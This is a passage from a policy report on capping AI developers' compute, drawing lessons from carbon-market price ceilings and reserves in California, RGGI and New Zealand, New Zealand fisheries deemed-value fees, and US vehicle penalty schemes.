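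Small errors in estimating monthly risk would greatly change the total. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk a month would have a combined risk of about 42 percent over 18 months. If the true monthly figure were 2 percent, the combined risk would be about 66 percent. The group notes that a risk report from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gives no numerical estimates of this kind. The group considers a well-run system of risk limits the best option, but also the one most vulnerable to pressure from companies and to misuse by a government that wants to punish a company it dislikes.

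### Reserving shares of a company's compute

Another of the AI Futures Project's options needs less judgment. Each company would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. It could use the remaining 5 percent for anything, including more capable models. Auditors inside the companies would check these percentages. Companies would also agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside, because otherwise the compute reserved for customers could contribute to their research.

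The publication rule means auditors don't have to decide what counts as safety research. A company that used the reserved 25 percent to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. The group would allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's design, since safety researchers might otherwise avoid working on the company's best systems. It suggests reserving about 5 percent at first and raising the share once the rule produces useful safety work without much progress in capabilities.

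The published research would still advance capabilities somewhat. When the group modelled the rule, it assumed that this research would have the same effect as another 5 percent of the company's compute, so the effective remainder was 10 percent.

A fixed share also allows more research compute as the company grows. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Five percent of that is $2.5 billion, up from about $830 million the year before. With the assumed leakage, the effective research budget in 2026 would be $5 billion, as much as OpenAI spent on all its R&D compute in 2024. To keep the allowed amount constant while total compute tripled, the government would have to cut the share from 5 percent to about 1.7 percent within a year.

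The shares therefore contain a kind of valve, because a company can get one more unit of unrestricted research compute by adding 20 units in total, with 14 for customers, five for published safety work and one for the research. If customers pay enough to cover the cost of serving them, the extra research unit costs the company little more than the safety work. A company with few customers would have to give its service away to get the same unit. Calero's cap, however, is a fixed amount of compute, so a company that triples its data centers gets no more compute for research.

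The project ran the minimums through its forecasting model, starting from the point where AI can do all software engineering. Most of the extra time came while AI capabilities were still fairly low, but the group would rather have it later, when AI is more dangerous and also more useful for safety research.

The square-root rule in Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose a company with 100 units of compute would otherwise use 50 for R&D, and the minimums leave it an effective 10. Research then runs at about 45 percent of its earlier speed. If the company's total compute triples, its effective research compute rises to 30 units and research recovers to about 77 percent of its earlier speed. Under a fixed cap of 10 units, research speed would stay at about 45 percent until the government raised the cap.

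The group would respond by measuring how capable the companies' models, including unreleased ones, are and adjusting the shares. It also offers an alternative that slows progress more at high levels of capability and less at low ones: companies could use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a conditional version of the same general approach. Once automated research passed a risk threshold, the government would give companies incentives, which could include a tax, to move resources from the risky work toward customers or toward making the research safer.

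The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already, with little preparation, require companies to slow down. A commenter on the group's post replied that no federal statute explicitly mentions compute allocation or capability caps, and that a new law with enforceable rules would take four to six years. Another commenter countered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Calero's tax would need an act of Congress in any case, since only Congress can levy a federal tax.

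METR's employee-level access at Anthropic is voluntary, and one commenter argued that a company could withdraw such access once an audit threatened to restrict its training. Bank examiners avoid this problem because the law requires banks to give them access.

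## Carbon markets with price ceilings and reserves

Governments have attached price ceilings and reserves to carbon caps for more than a decade, and three carbon markets provide useful records. California has a price ceiling above a two-part reserve, and buyers have never needed either. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a market for power plants in the north-eastern United States, has a small reserve that buyers have emptied several times. New Zealand began with a price ceiling that had no quantity limit and replaced it with a reserve, which sold out within its first year. In all three markets, a permit covers one ton of emissions, and its holder can save it for a later year.

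### California's three prices

Each year CARB, California's regulator, moves some of the permits under its cap into a reserve. It offers them at two fixed prices. If the reserve runs out, it can sell unlimited extra permits at a third price, the ceiling. CARB's *Cost Containment Information* lists all three:

| Year | Lower reserve price | Upper reserve price | Price ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $41.40 | $53.20 | $65.00 |
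| 2022 | $46.05 | $59.17 | $72.29 |
| 2023 | $51.92 | $66.71 | $81.50 |
| 2024 | $56.20 | $72.21 | $88.22 |
| 2025 | $60.47 | $77.70 | $94.92 |
| 2026 | $65.31 | $83.92 | $102.52 |

The prices rise each year by 5 percent plus inflation, which has made them 58 percent higher than in 2021.

According to CARB's *2026 Annual Allowance Price Containment Reserve Notice* (2025), the reserve holds 66.8 million permits at the lower price and 89.5 million at the upper one. CARB offers a reserve sale every September, before companies must hand in permits in November. It offers one in other quarters only if the previous auction's price reached 60 percent of the lower reserve price, a threshold of $39.19 in 2026. It cancels a sale if nobody qualifies to bid (CARB, *Reserve Sale Information*).

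Only sales at the price ceiling raise the total above the cap, because the reserve's permits come from under it. CARB may hold a ceiling sale when the reserve is empty and at least one company still has too few permits to cover what it owes. Buyers can't resell these ceiling units or save them for another year.

Nobody appears ever to have bought one. The state's expert advisers reported in the *2025 Annual Report of the Independent Emissions Market Advisory Committee* (IEMAC, 2026) that the market had never triggered the reserve or come close to the ceiling. CARB (2026) still offered all 66.8 million lower-priced permits in its notice for the September 2026 sale. Permits sold for $27.94 in February, according to CARB's *California and Quebec release summary results from 46th joint cap-and-invest allowance auction* (2026). That was the lowest price the auction rules allow. By August the price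 had risen to $32.48, still half the lower reserve price.

### A make-good rule repealed before its first use

The 2017 law that created California's price ceiling also required CARB to make up for any extra emissions the ceiling allowed. CARB had to spend the revenue from ceiling units on emission cuts elsewhere, at least one ton for each ton sold. According to a California Legislature analysis of the later bill, the cuts had to be real, permanent and verifiable, and go beyond what the law already required. IEMAC says most people expected CARB to buy carbon offsets, which are credits for cutting or absorbing emissions outside the market.

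Companies could not undo the effect of this rule by buying more ceiling units the following year, because it did not lower a later cap. But the cuts had to come from outside the market. If CARB had bought back ordinary permits while the ceiling was in use, companies would have replaced each one with another ceiling unit.

Offsets also have to reduce emissions by the amount claimed, and IEMAC has raised concerns about their quality in several reports. If CARB sold a million ceiling units and bought a million offsets, but a fifth of the offsets achieved nothing, emissions would be 200,000 tons higher than if they had all worked. CARB could guard against this by buying more than one offset per unit, since IEMAC thinks offsets could cost less than the ceiling price.

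In 2025 the legislature repealed the requirement. Revenue from ceiling units would now go into a Climate Mitigation Fund, and legislators would decide how to spend it. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Overview of New Updates to Cap And Invest* (2026) mentions direct rebates as one possible use. IEMAC warned that the change could allow essentially unlimited emissions at the ceiling with nothing to offset them.

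The committee's report suggests that legislators could still fund measurable cuts, for example by subsidizing electric vehicles or heat pumps, but notes that these may cost more per ton than the ceiling price. If a subsidy program cut emissions at $300 a ton (an invented figure), the $102.52 from one ceiling unit would pay for about a third of a ton. When counting the cuts, CARB would also have to leave out vehicles and heat pumps that people would have bought anyway.

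CARB never had to apply the rule, so it had not failed. Legislators wanted the money for households. Any make-good rule that spends ceiling revenue has this weakness, because the revenue comes in when permits are expensive, which is also when voters most want help with their bills.

### The 2026 revision

CARB's board approved the latest revision of the market in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 September. The revision removes 118 million permits from the budgets for 2027 to 2030 and about 900 million from later years. According to CARB (2026), the cap will fall by 11 percent a year instead of 4 percent until 2030. The revision also adds post-2030 permits to the reserve.

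At the same time, CARB created a pool of up to 118 million permits above the cap, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California extends its key climate program, but critics say it's being weakened* (2026). Factories and refineries can apply for them if they invest in cutting their emissions. CARB's first draft would have taken these permits from future budgets, so each one issued early would have meant one fewer later. According to CARB's *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking* (2026), the new pool leaves those future permits to be auctioned, which raises money for the state. Within a year, California had given up two ways of making up for emissions above the cap, both times to free money for other uses.

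If CARB issues the whole pool, it will put back as many permits as it removed for 2027 to 2030, though some may not arrive until the 2030s. CARB argues that one permit can pay for equipment that cuts emissions for many years. It will also retire permits that companies don't use in time, and its staff must evaluate the program before issuing any. Companies earn these permits through approved investments, much as Calero would let developers earn extra compute with a safety case.

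Some independent refineries also have until November 2029, instead of November 2027, to hand in the permits they owe, according to Mondaq's *California's Cap-and-Invest Overhaul and the Expansion of North America's Largest Carbon Market* (2026). They still owe the permits, but the delay helps the companies that would struggle most with a shortage. An environmental group has sued over the revision, arguing that CARB made large changes late in the process without adequate environmental review.

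A tighter cap makes it more likely that someone will use the reserve. Mondaq reports that CARB's economic analysis estimated an average permit price of about $68 under the revision and $44 without it. IEMAC describes a more optimistic simulation, run by Greenline Insights for the Environmental Defense Fund, in which the state could remove 154 million permits before 2031 and prices would stay below the reserve levels afterwards. Some committee members cautioned that other models, with different assumptions, had produced higher prices.

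Saved permits are a larger cushion than the reserve. They totaled about 379 million at the end of 2024, according to a presentation by Cullenward (2026), the committee's vice chair. That is more than twice the number in the reserve and three times the cut for 2027 to 2030. The presentation also shows that CARB chose the smallest of three cuts it had considered. The other two would have removed 264 million and 392 million permits by 2030.

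### RGGI's small reserve

RGGI's member states cut their cap from 165 million tons to 91 million in 2014 because it was too loose. They also added a reserve of permits beyond the cap, which opens when the auction price reaches a trigger. JD Supra's *Sold-Out RGGI Auction Triggers Cost Containment Reserve (Which Sells Out, Too)* (2014) gives the original trigger price as $4 in 2014 and $6 in 2015, rising to $10 in 2017 and by 2.5 percent a year after that. The trigger was $13 in 2021 and has since risen by 7 percent a year.

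Auction results show that buyers used the reserve in at least four years:

| Auction | Trigger price | Reserve permits sold | Increase in that auction's supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | $4.00 | 5.0 million | 27% |
| December 2021 | $13.00 | 3.9 million | 17% |
| December 2023 | $14.88 | 5.6 million | 25% |
| March 2024 | $15.92 | 8.4 million | 53% |

The 2014 figures come from Breaking Energy's *RGGI releases results of first carbon auction under new cap* (2014). The five million permits from the reserve equalled 5.5 percent of that year's cap. The states had just lowered the cap by 74 million tons, and the reserve permits restored about one-fifteenth of that cut.

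The original trigger schedule gave companies a good reason to buy permits early and save them. A permit bought for $4 in 2014 and kept until 2017 would cost $4.63, including interest at 5 percent a year. The reserve would not open in 2017 until the price reached $10, so a company that expected a tight market could save several dollars a permit by buying early. The later trigger increases of 7 percent a year are closer to an ordinary return on investment and make buying early less attractive.

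Buyers bought the whole 2024 reserve at the year's first auction, leaving none for the other three (RGGI 2024). The price reached the trigger again in June, but the states had no reserve permits left to sell. In December the price was $20.05, 26 percent above the trigger (RGGI 2024).

Acadia Center's *RGGI 64th Auction* (2024) argues that the states set the trigger too low. The group, which campaigns for stricter limits, points out that the price had reached the trigger at three auctions in a row, although the reserve was meant for extraordinary circumstances. This supports its complaint that the trigger was reached too often, but whether the trigger was too low also depends on how much harm the extra emissions cause.

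The states have also lowered their caps to account for permits that companies bought early and saved. This can offset some of the reserve's effect, but only while the permits remain unused. If a power plant buys a reserve permit and uses it at once, an adjustment based on saved permits doesn't count it. A full make-good rule would subtract every reserve permit sold, whether or not its buyer had used it.

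### Paying NZ$25 and keeping the permit

New Zealand's first price ceiling, the fixed-price option, let companies pay the government NZ$25 for each ton they owed instead of handing in a permit, with no limit on quantity. Few had reason to do so while cheap foreign credits were available, though Carbon News' *Emitters choose to pay $2.5 million* (2012) reports that some paid anyway. Their payments covered 100,000 tons. A few companies may have preferred paying the government to trading credits.

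The government closed the market to foreign credits in 2015. The permit price then rose to NZ$25 and no higher, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Emissions need both price and cap*.

Carbon Pulse's *Emitters paid fixed price for more than half* (2019) reports that companies used the fixed price of NZ$25 a ton for more than half of the 32.8 million tons they owed for 2018 emissions. They therefore paid at least NZ$410 million. A company could pay the fixed price even if it held enough permits to cover its emissions, and keep the permits. Permits were trading near NZ$25, so paying cost about the same as handing in permits, but a company that kept its permits would gain if the government later raised or removed the ceiling.

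*Policy Decision to Amend the Fixed Price Option* (Gulliver, 2020) recommended letting companies use the option for their 2020 emissions, and the government raised the option's price to NZ$35. It then replaced the option with auctions that had a limited reserve. By September 2022, permits sold for NZ$85.40, more than three times what companies had paid to keep them before the price increase.

California's rule that only companies short of permits can buy ceiling units would have stopped a company from doing this directly. But a company could get around the rule by selling its permit for NZ$25 to an investor, who would save it, and then paying the government NZ$25 for its emissions. California makes this harder by limiting how many permits a company or a group of related companies may hold. A compute regulator with a price ceiling would need similar limits, or permits that expire at the end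 of the year.

### New Zealand's reserve sells out

Under the new system for 2021, described in Anderson Lloyd's *Emissions Trading Scheme*, New Zealand's government would auction 19 million permits in four equal sales and release up to seven million more from a reserve if the price reached NZ$50. At the third auction, on 1 September, buyers took the entire reserve along with the regular 4.75 million permits. They paid NZ$53.85 each, according to Carbon Pulse's *New Zealand sells entire 2021 cost containment reserve* (2021), and prices kept rising in private trading afterwards. The reserve more than doubled the size of the auction and added over a third to the year's planned sales.

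The Ministry for the Environment's *NZ ETS interim auction monitor report* (2021) says traders had expected the price to reach the trigger but may not have expected the whole reserve to sell. About 41 percent of the bidders had no legal duty to hand in permits, so they may have been buying to save or resell. One bidder bought 37 percent of the permits sold, but it could have been a fuel company that had to hand in many permits. These figures are therefore only weak evidence of hoarding.

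For 2022 the government set the trigger at NZ$70 instead of the planned NZ$51, and raised the lowest price it would accept from NZ$20.40 to NZ$30. The Ministry for the Environment's *Release of updates to NZ ETS regulations and SGG levy* shows that it kept the reserve at seven million permits. The NZ Herald reported that buyers took about 5.7 million of them at NZ$70 in March, leaving 1.3 million for the rest of the year. The June auction price was NZ$76. The price could pass the trigger only after buyers had taken the remaining 1.3 million, so the reserve had added 14 million permits in two years.

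A higher trigger had therefore made the extra permits more expensive without keeping them out of the market. The government would have had to shrink the reserve to limit their number directly. Instead, it later cut the regular auctions, from 14.1 million permits in 2024 to six million in 2025. The 2025 reserve, at 7.1 million, was larger than that year's regular auctions combined. A reserve that stays the same size adds proportionally more to a cap as the cap shrinks. If a compute cap grew, the reserve would add proportionally less. Ten extra units, for example, are 10 percent of a cap of 100 but only 2.5 percent of a cap of 400.

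### Prices near the trigger

Auction prices often equaled the trigger price, mostly because a reserve holds the price there until it runs out. This happened in RGGI in March 2014, December 2021 and December 2023. Revenue from RGGI's March 2024 auction implies a price of about $16.00, a few cents above the trigger. When an auction clears at the trigger with permits left in the reserve, as New Zealand's did in March 2022, it shows that the reserve was large enough that day, but not that the price would have been the same without it.

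New Zealand's earlier price ceiling is better evidence that a ceiling can set the market price. The permit price stopped at NZ$25 while the government offered an unlimited alternative at that price, and rose to NZ$35 after the government raised its offer. The cost of meeting the limit on permits had not suddenly risen 40 percent, so the ceiling had probably been holding the price down. Companies also knew that auctions were coming, which may have contributed to the rise.

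California's permits sold at the minimum price in February 2026, when the lower of the two prices that trigger sales from the reserve was more than twice as high. Announcing a trigger price evidently does not pull the market price up toward it when permits are plentiful.

Acadia Center's *RGGI auction sets new highs, demonstrates need for climate and justice reforms* describes the market as already oversupplied when the reserve opened at the December 2021 auction. Permits can be plentiful and still expensive if companies expect a shortage later and buy ahead. A price trigger can therefore open a reserve in response to stockpiling as well as a present shortage. Developers who expected a tighter compute cap could likewise buy permits early and open a reserve years before they needed it.

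### Where the saved permits came from

New Zealand has the largest stock of permits relative to its market. From 2016/17 to 2024/25, private accounts held 3.0 to 6.3 times as many permits as companies handed in each year, according to Altiorem's *A guide to the New Zealand emissions trading scheme* (2026). Not all of these permits are spare. The New Zealand government's *Regulatory Impact Statement 2025 update to New Zealand Emissions Trading Scheme limits* (2025) notes that owners hold some to meet future obligations and others as investments. *2023 update to the New Zealand Emissions Trading Scheme* (2025) reports that the government's climate advisers estimated that 33 to 66 million permits were surplus to the market's needs.

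The NZ$25 payment option and the reserve could account for a large part of that surplus. Each time a company paid NZ$25 instead of handing in a permit, one more permit stayed in the market, whoever owned it. Payments for 2018 left at least 16.4 million extra permits in circulation. Adding the 14 million from the reserve brings the total to more than 30 million, which is close to the low estimate of the surplus and almost half of the high one. Payments for other years would add to this total.

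This count cannot show how many of those particular permits people saved, because permits are interchangeable. The stock also had other sources. The Otago Daily Times describes an unresolved stockpile left from the years when companies could use poor-quality foreign credits, and forest owners earn permits for the carbon their trees absorb. But the fixed-price option clearly made the surplus larger, and because it had no limit, it added more in a single year than the reserve did in two.

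Comparing New Zealand with California helps separate the effect of a valve from that of a generous cap. California's companies had saved about 379 million permits without buying any from the ceiling or the reserve, so the whole stock came from the ordinary market and would have built up without the valves. New Zealand would also have had saved permits without a valve, but fewer.

### Whether the valves raised emissions

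No econometric study appears to isolate the effect of any of these valves on emissions. Such a study would have to estimate what companies would have emitted without the extra permits. Auction bids could help, since they show roughly what price buyers would have paid if fewer permits had been sold. Researchers would then have to separate the effect of that price on emissions from the effects of fuel costs, the weather and other climate policies.

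Permit counts at least show how far the price ceilings and reserves raised the legal limit on emissions. California's ceiling and reserve added no permits. RGGI's reserve added at least 22.9 million over the four years in the table. New Zealand's ceiling and reserve allowed more than 30 million tons of emissions beyond what the permits companies handed in and the regular auctions could have covered. Emissions rise by the full amount added if companies eventually use every extra permit and the government never removes others to compensate.

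Extra permits may not raise emissions until long after they are sold, because companies can save them. The New Zealand government's 2025 assessment warns that companies can hand in surplus permits instead of reducing emissions, which makes it harder for the government to meet a later target. Comparing emissions just before and just after a reserve sale could therefore wrongly suggest that the sale did no harm.

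New Zealand's minimum auction price has since removed some of the excess. Permits sold privately for less than the NZ$68 minimum throughout 2025, so nobody bought any at that year's four auctions. ICAP's *Compare ETS* reports that the government permanently withdrew the six million unsold regular permits and the 7.1 million in the reserve. Withdrawing the regular permits reduced planned supply by about two fifths of what the reserve had added in 2021 and 2022. The reserve permits should not count toward that reduction, because they would have entered the market only at a high price.

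This worked somewhat like a make-good rule, though it did not track what the valve had sold. Saved permits kept prices low, which kept buyers away from the auctions, and the law then cancelled the unsold permits. According to Altiorem's summary, 11 of the 21 auctions between March 2021 and March 2026 sold nothing. One advantage of this method is that officials don't have to lower the cap again after companies have complained about its cost. But it takes effect only if demand falls far enough. If demand for permits had grown as fast as demand for compute has, the auctions would have sold out and the government would have had nothing to cancel.

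Other markets have more deliberately adjusted supply in response to saved permits or low prices. IEMAC notes that the European Union's market can retire permits from future auctions when companies have saved too many. RGGI once had a rule that withheld permits when prices were low, but the states have dropped it.

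## New Zealand fisheries and fees that rise with the excess

New Zealand's carbon market once let companies pay a flat NZ$25 for each ton they owed. The country's fisheries rules also let people pay to exceed a limit, but for most fish stocks the price per kilogram rises with the size of the excess. These charges, called deemed values, have been the main way of handling excess catch since 2001, and officials have reviewed them several times.

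### Catch limits, catch rights and deemed values

The quota system covers 642 fish stocks, according to Fisheries New Zealand's *Review of deemed value rates for October 2022* (2022). A stock is one or more species in one area, and the government caps each stock's annual commercial catch. People and companies own shares in each stock's quota. On the first day of the fishing year, every owner receives annual catch entitlement (ACE) in proportion to its share. ACE works like a compute permit, because it covers a certain weight of fish and its holder can use or sell it. Most fishers lease theirs from quota owners, according to the Environmental Defence Society (2026), which campaigns for stricter protection of fish stocks.

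A fisher who catches more than their annual catch entitlement (ACE) covers can buy more ACE afterwards or pay the deemed value of each extra kilogram. Fishers have this flexibility because they cannot accurately predict their catches of many stocks, according to Fisheries New Zealand's *Deemed Values Working Group Final Report* (2020).

Before 2001, fishing without the necessary catch rights was a crime. Now a fisher who pays the deemed value may sell the extra fish and faces no further sanction for the excess. The New Zealand Government's *Changes proposed for deemed value of fish* (2026) calls the charge a fee. LegaSea's *A fine is meant to change behaviour* (2026), from a group that speaks for recreational fishers, treats it as a fine and argues that it should make fishers change what they do. In economic terms it is an exceedance fee, since payment settles the matter. The penalties apply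 to fishers who don't pay. If a fisher owes more than $1,000, the government suspends its permit until it pays, and any commercial fishing in the meantime is illegal. (Fisheries amounts are in New Zealand dollars.)

Fishers also face a hard limit for 74 stocks, mostly shellfish, lobsters and eels. A fisher who exceeds their ACE for one of these stocks by more than a set amount may no longer fish in that stock's area.

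Fishers who pay the fee do not have to make up for the excess by catching less the following year. option4's *Analysis of Deemed Value Review* objects that ministers do not allow for this excess catch when they set the limits. Fishers may, however, carry up to 10 percent of their unused annual catch entitlement (ACE) into the next year if they meet certain conditions.

### A snapper fisher's bill

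The Ministry for Primary Industries' *Fisheries (Total Allowable Catch, Total Allowable Commercial Catch, and Deemed Value Rates)* (2015), a legal notice that officials regularly amend, lists the rates in force in July 2026. The rates for SNA1, the snapper stock with the largest commercial limit, have eight steps. Each rate applies only to the kilograms within its step, like the bands of an income tax. The table shows what two fishers would owe before sales tax if each held ACE for 10,000 kilograms.

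| Excess as a share of ACE | Rate per kilogram | Fisher 10% over | Fisher 60% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | $8 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 5% to 10% | $10 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 10% to 20% | $12 | – | $12,000 |
| 20% to 30% | $14 | – | $14,000 |
| 30% to 40% | $16 | – | $16,000 |
| 40% to 50% | $18 | – | $18,000 |
| 50% to 60% | $20 | – | $20,000 |
| Above 60% | $22 | – | – |
| **Total** | | **$9,000** | **$89,000** |

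The second fisher has six times as much excess as the first but pays almost ten times as much.

The Ministry for Primary Industries' *Current Deemed value rates* explains that fishers receive a monthly comparison of their catch and their ACE, and pay an interim rate on any excess during the first 11 months of the year. For this stock the interim rate is $7.20 per kilogram, so the first fisher pays $7,200 for its 1,000 extra kilograms. If it then buys ACE for all of them, it gets the $7,200 back. If it buys ACE for only half, it is less than 5 percent over and owes $4,000 in total for the year. If it buys none, it owes another $1,800 at the end of the year.

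The interim rate does not rise with the excess, so the second fisher pays $43,200 during the year and still owes $45,800 at the end, more than half of its bill. A company could overfish heavily, pay only the interim charges and go into liquidation before the final bill arrives. A working group on deemed values warned of this in 2005, and ministers have since raised most interim rates to 90 percent of the basic annual rate. The increase nearly closes the gap between the interim charges and the full bill when the excess is small, but not when it is large.

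Other stocks have different steps. Under the standard schedule, the basic rate applies to excess of up to 20 percent, then rises in steps to twice the basic rate for any excess above 100 percent. With a basic rate of $8, the second fisher would owe $57,600 under that schedule. Hoki has two rates, $0.90 for the first 2 percent and $1.30 after that. A minority of stocks have a flat rate.

Because the steps are percentages, a company can't lower its bill by splitting up. Ten companies, each with a tenth of the ACE and a tenth of the excess, would all be over by the same percentage as the original. If the steps in a compute fee were based on the number of units over the limit, splitting up could lower the bill. But percentages favour large holders. A fisher with ACE for 100,000 kilograms of snapper pays $40,000 for an excess of 5,000 kilograms, while one with ACE for 10,000 kilograms pays $69,000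 for the same excess.

### Too low or too high

The fee influences two decisions. Before setting out, a fisher compares it with the profit on the extra fish. Once the fish are on deck, the cost of catching them has already been paid, so the fisher compares the fee with their full price at port.

Suppose fresh fish sells for $10 a kilogram and costs $4 to catch (invented figures). If the fee is below $6, fishers can profit by overfishing deliberately. If it is above $10, they lose money on every extra kilogram they land, so they would do better to throw the fish overboard or report a false weight or species. A fee between $6 and $10 discourages both deliberate overfishing and dumping or misreporting. The risk of being caught dumping raises the upper figure somewhat. The Environmental Defence Society reports that, in practice, the fee for most stocks is between the price of ACE and the price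 of the fish at port.

The right range for the fee differs between fishers. Fisheries New Zealand notes that line-caught fish landed fresh can sell for two or three times as much as fish of the same stock that trawlers land frozen. If the frozen fish in the example sells for $4 and costs $2 to catch, its range is $2 to $4, which does not overlap with the range for fresh fish. Any single fee will be too low for the boats that land fresh fish, too high for the freezer trawlers, or both.

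In 2026, the government proposed a bill that would let officials set separate fee rates for inshore fish caught by deepwater freezer boats, NZ Herald reported. The government said these boats had to freeze their catch on long trips but paid a fee close to the price of fresh fish.

The Environmental Defence Society opposed the change and pointed out that officials had preferred to keep the existing rules. It concluded that the fee was working, citing official figures that deepwater operators' deemed value payments for inshore stocks fell from $2.3 million in 2019/20 to $615,000 in 2023/24. The group may be right, but payments also fall when fishers buy more ACE or dump more fish, so the figures alone don't prove that the boats caught less.

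The bill stalled in June 2026. Greenpeace's *Jones fails to force through Fisheries Amendment Bill before election* (2026) reports that it would not progress before that year's election. Tukaki's *Fisheries Bill Dead in the Water Stalls as Public Backlash Forces Retreat* (2026) also links the delay to public opposition.

When a net brings up several species at once, there may be no fee that prevents both overfishing and dumping. Suppose each kilogram of the $10 fish comes up with nine kilograms of another species that the fisher has the right to catch, at a profit of $1 per kilogram. The fee would have to exceed $15 to make the trip unprofitable, but at any fee above $10 the fisher can make the trip anyway and dump the $10 fish to avoid paying. Fisheries New Zealand recognizes in its report that a rising fee can cancel out the value of the other species, but warns that a fee above the landed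 price encourages dumping and may require stricter monitoring.

### Limits that fishers kept exceeding

From 2001/02 to 2006/07, fishers paid about $10 million a year in deemed values, the fees for catching more than their annual catch entitlement (ACE). The government changed the rules in 2007, partly because some fishers were exceeding their ACE on purpose. The reform, which the fisheries ministry describes in MFish (2007), replaced rates based on broad categories with rates based on an analysis of each stock. It also allowed interim rates above half the annual rate and fees that rose with the excess. The *Summary of Current Guidelines for Setting Deemed Values* (2007) set the aim of keeping the fee above the price of ACE wherever the catch limit was restraining fishers.

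Payments then fell by about half, which Fisheries New Zealand attributes to the reform. If fees rose on average, the reported excess must have fallen by more than half. This is good evidence that fishers responded to the higher fees, but weaker evidence that they killed fewer fish, because we can't tell from the payments how much they dumped.

Excess catch continued for a few stocks. The next table shows, for two of them, the catch as a percentage of the available ACE and the total deemed values that fishers paid.

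| Fishing year | Ling (LIN7) | Payments | Kingfish (KIN7) | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013/14 | 104% | $418,000 | 131% | $149,000 |
| 2014/15 | 108% | $838,000 | 142% | $59,000 |
| 2015/16 | 109% | $963,000 | 173% | $113,000 |
| 2016/17 | 110% | $1,070,000 | 309% | $193,000 |
| 2017/18 | 113% | $1,696,000 | 284% | $536,000 |

This one ling stock accounted for more than a fifth of all payments in the decade to 2017/18, and ten stocks accounted for over half. Total payments reached $7.8 million in 2017/18, the most in ten years. Fisheries New Zealand did not think fishers had gone back to deliberately exceeding their rights. Its report lists other possible causes of persistent excess: fish may have become more common since officials set the limit, the limit may be lower than the unavoidable bycatch, or quota owners may not be offering enough ACE for sale.

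Kingfish catches reached almost three times the available annual catch entitlement (ACE), so the fee did not hold the catch to the limit. The excess alone does not show whether the fee or the limit was wrong. The working group recommended that officials examine both when catches repeatedly exceed the limit.

### Fish that nobody reports

Dumping leaves no record at port, so it is much harder to measure, and Fisheries New Zealand's report gives no estimate of it. The report does note that a high fee can push reported landings below the available ACE even when the true catch is above it, and that officials' checks at the time would have missed such a stock. The fee can therefore appear most effective for the stocks where fishers conceal the most catch.

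In the Otago Daily Times' *Bill slammed as 'beginning of the end for our fish stocks'*, Sam Woolford of LegaSea says that reported discards rose by about 46 percent after the government introduced cameras on boats, and by closer to 1,000 percent for snapper and kingfish. If fishers discarded as much as before and only the reporting changed, they had previously reported about one in eleven of the snapper and kingfish they threw back.

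These figures come from a campaign group and do not isolate the effect of the fee. Fishers must return undersized fish to the sea, so many of the discards may have been legal. But the figures are still evidence that self-reported catches were unreliable before the cameras arrived. The 2026 bill would keep camera footage available for enforcement but exempt it from the law that lets the public request official information.

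### Slow changes to the rates

Officials can propose new rates every year, but they usually change few. In 2023 Fisheries New Zealand (2023) chose three stocks for a separate rate review, and the minister's letter on *Changes to fisheries sustainability measures for the 2023 October Round* (2023) reports rate decisions for three stocks, less than half a percent of the total.

Even agreed reforms took years to implement. Guidelines from 2012 recommended setting interim rates at 90 percent of the annual rate, but the rates for 462 stocks were still below that level in 2019. The minister then adjusted 362 of these rates at once, according to the *Summary Report on the 2020 April Sustainability Round Decisions* (2020). The working group found that new rates could lag behind events by up to 18 months, partly because the law did not allow changes during the fishing year.

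The group also heard that setting the fee above the price of ACE could be circular. Its report cites a 2014 study by Stewart and Leaver for this concern. When ACE is scarce, its price rises to just below the fee, because buyers would pay the fee rather than a higher price. Officials then raise the fee to keep it above the price of ACE, and the price rises again. The increases should stop once the fee exceeds what the right to catch another kilogram is worth to fishers, so they could help officials find the right level. In a mixed fishery, though, that level may be high enough to encourage dumping.

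### Charging for excess compute

A compute regulator could set fees that rise with the excess, as the snapper schedule does. A developer that slightly underestimated its needs would pay a moderate fee, while one that exceeded its permits by 60 percent would pay much more per unit. Charging monthly, with refunds for developers that later bought permits, would keep the permit market active. The monthly rate should also rise with the excess, so that the regulator isn't left with unpaid bills.

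Linking the fee to the value of the excess would be harder for compute than for fish. Fish have a price at port, but developers use research compute themselves, so nobody observes what an extra unit is worth. Officials have a similar problem with fishing companies that supply their own boats with ACE, because they can learn little about the market from the prices these companies charge themselves. The price of compute permits would be a useful guide if the regulator allowed for the fee's effect on it. The regulator would also have to act faster, because training compute grows eightfold in 18 months if it quadruples each year.

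Much of the case for leniency toward fishers does not apply to compute, because fishers can catch the wrong fish by accident, while large training runs are deliberate. Developers can estimate the compute before they start, so a regulator could demand payment in advance or refuse permission. New Zealand's hard limits for individual fishers work too slowly for compute. A fisher who exceeds the limit in one month is banned only from the start of the month after next, and a ten-week training run could be nearly finished by then.

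Developers also have more reason to hide excess compute than fishers have to dump excess fish. A fisher who dumps fish avoids the fee but loses the sale, so landing and reporting the fish is still more profitable as long as the fee is below the port price. A developer that hides a training run avoids the fee and keeps the model, more like a fisher who lands the fish but reports a different species. Both save money by cheating if the expected penalty plus the cost of hiding the excess is less than the fee.

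Suppose an extra unit of compute is worth $15 million to a developer, and the regulator charges $16 million for each unit over the cap to deter excess use. If auditors discover half of all unreported use, and hiding it costs nothing, the penalty for not reporting must exceed $30 million per unit. With a smaller penalty, the developer would gain on average by using the extra compute and not reporting it.

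## US vehicle and engine rules that let manufacturers pay

Two US schemes have let manufacturers pay when they miss a standard, one for the fuel economy of cars and light trucks and one for pollution from heavy truck engines. Under both, the charge per vehicle or engine grows with the shortfall, much as New Zealand's deemed values grow with the excess catch. Congress cut the fuel economy charge to zero in 2025. The truck engine charge rises every year by formula, but competitors twice persuaded a court to strike down rules that let one struggling company pay it.

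### Paying by the tenth of a mile per gallon

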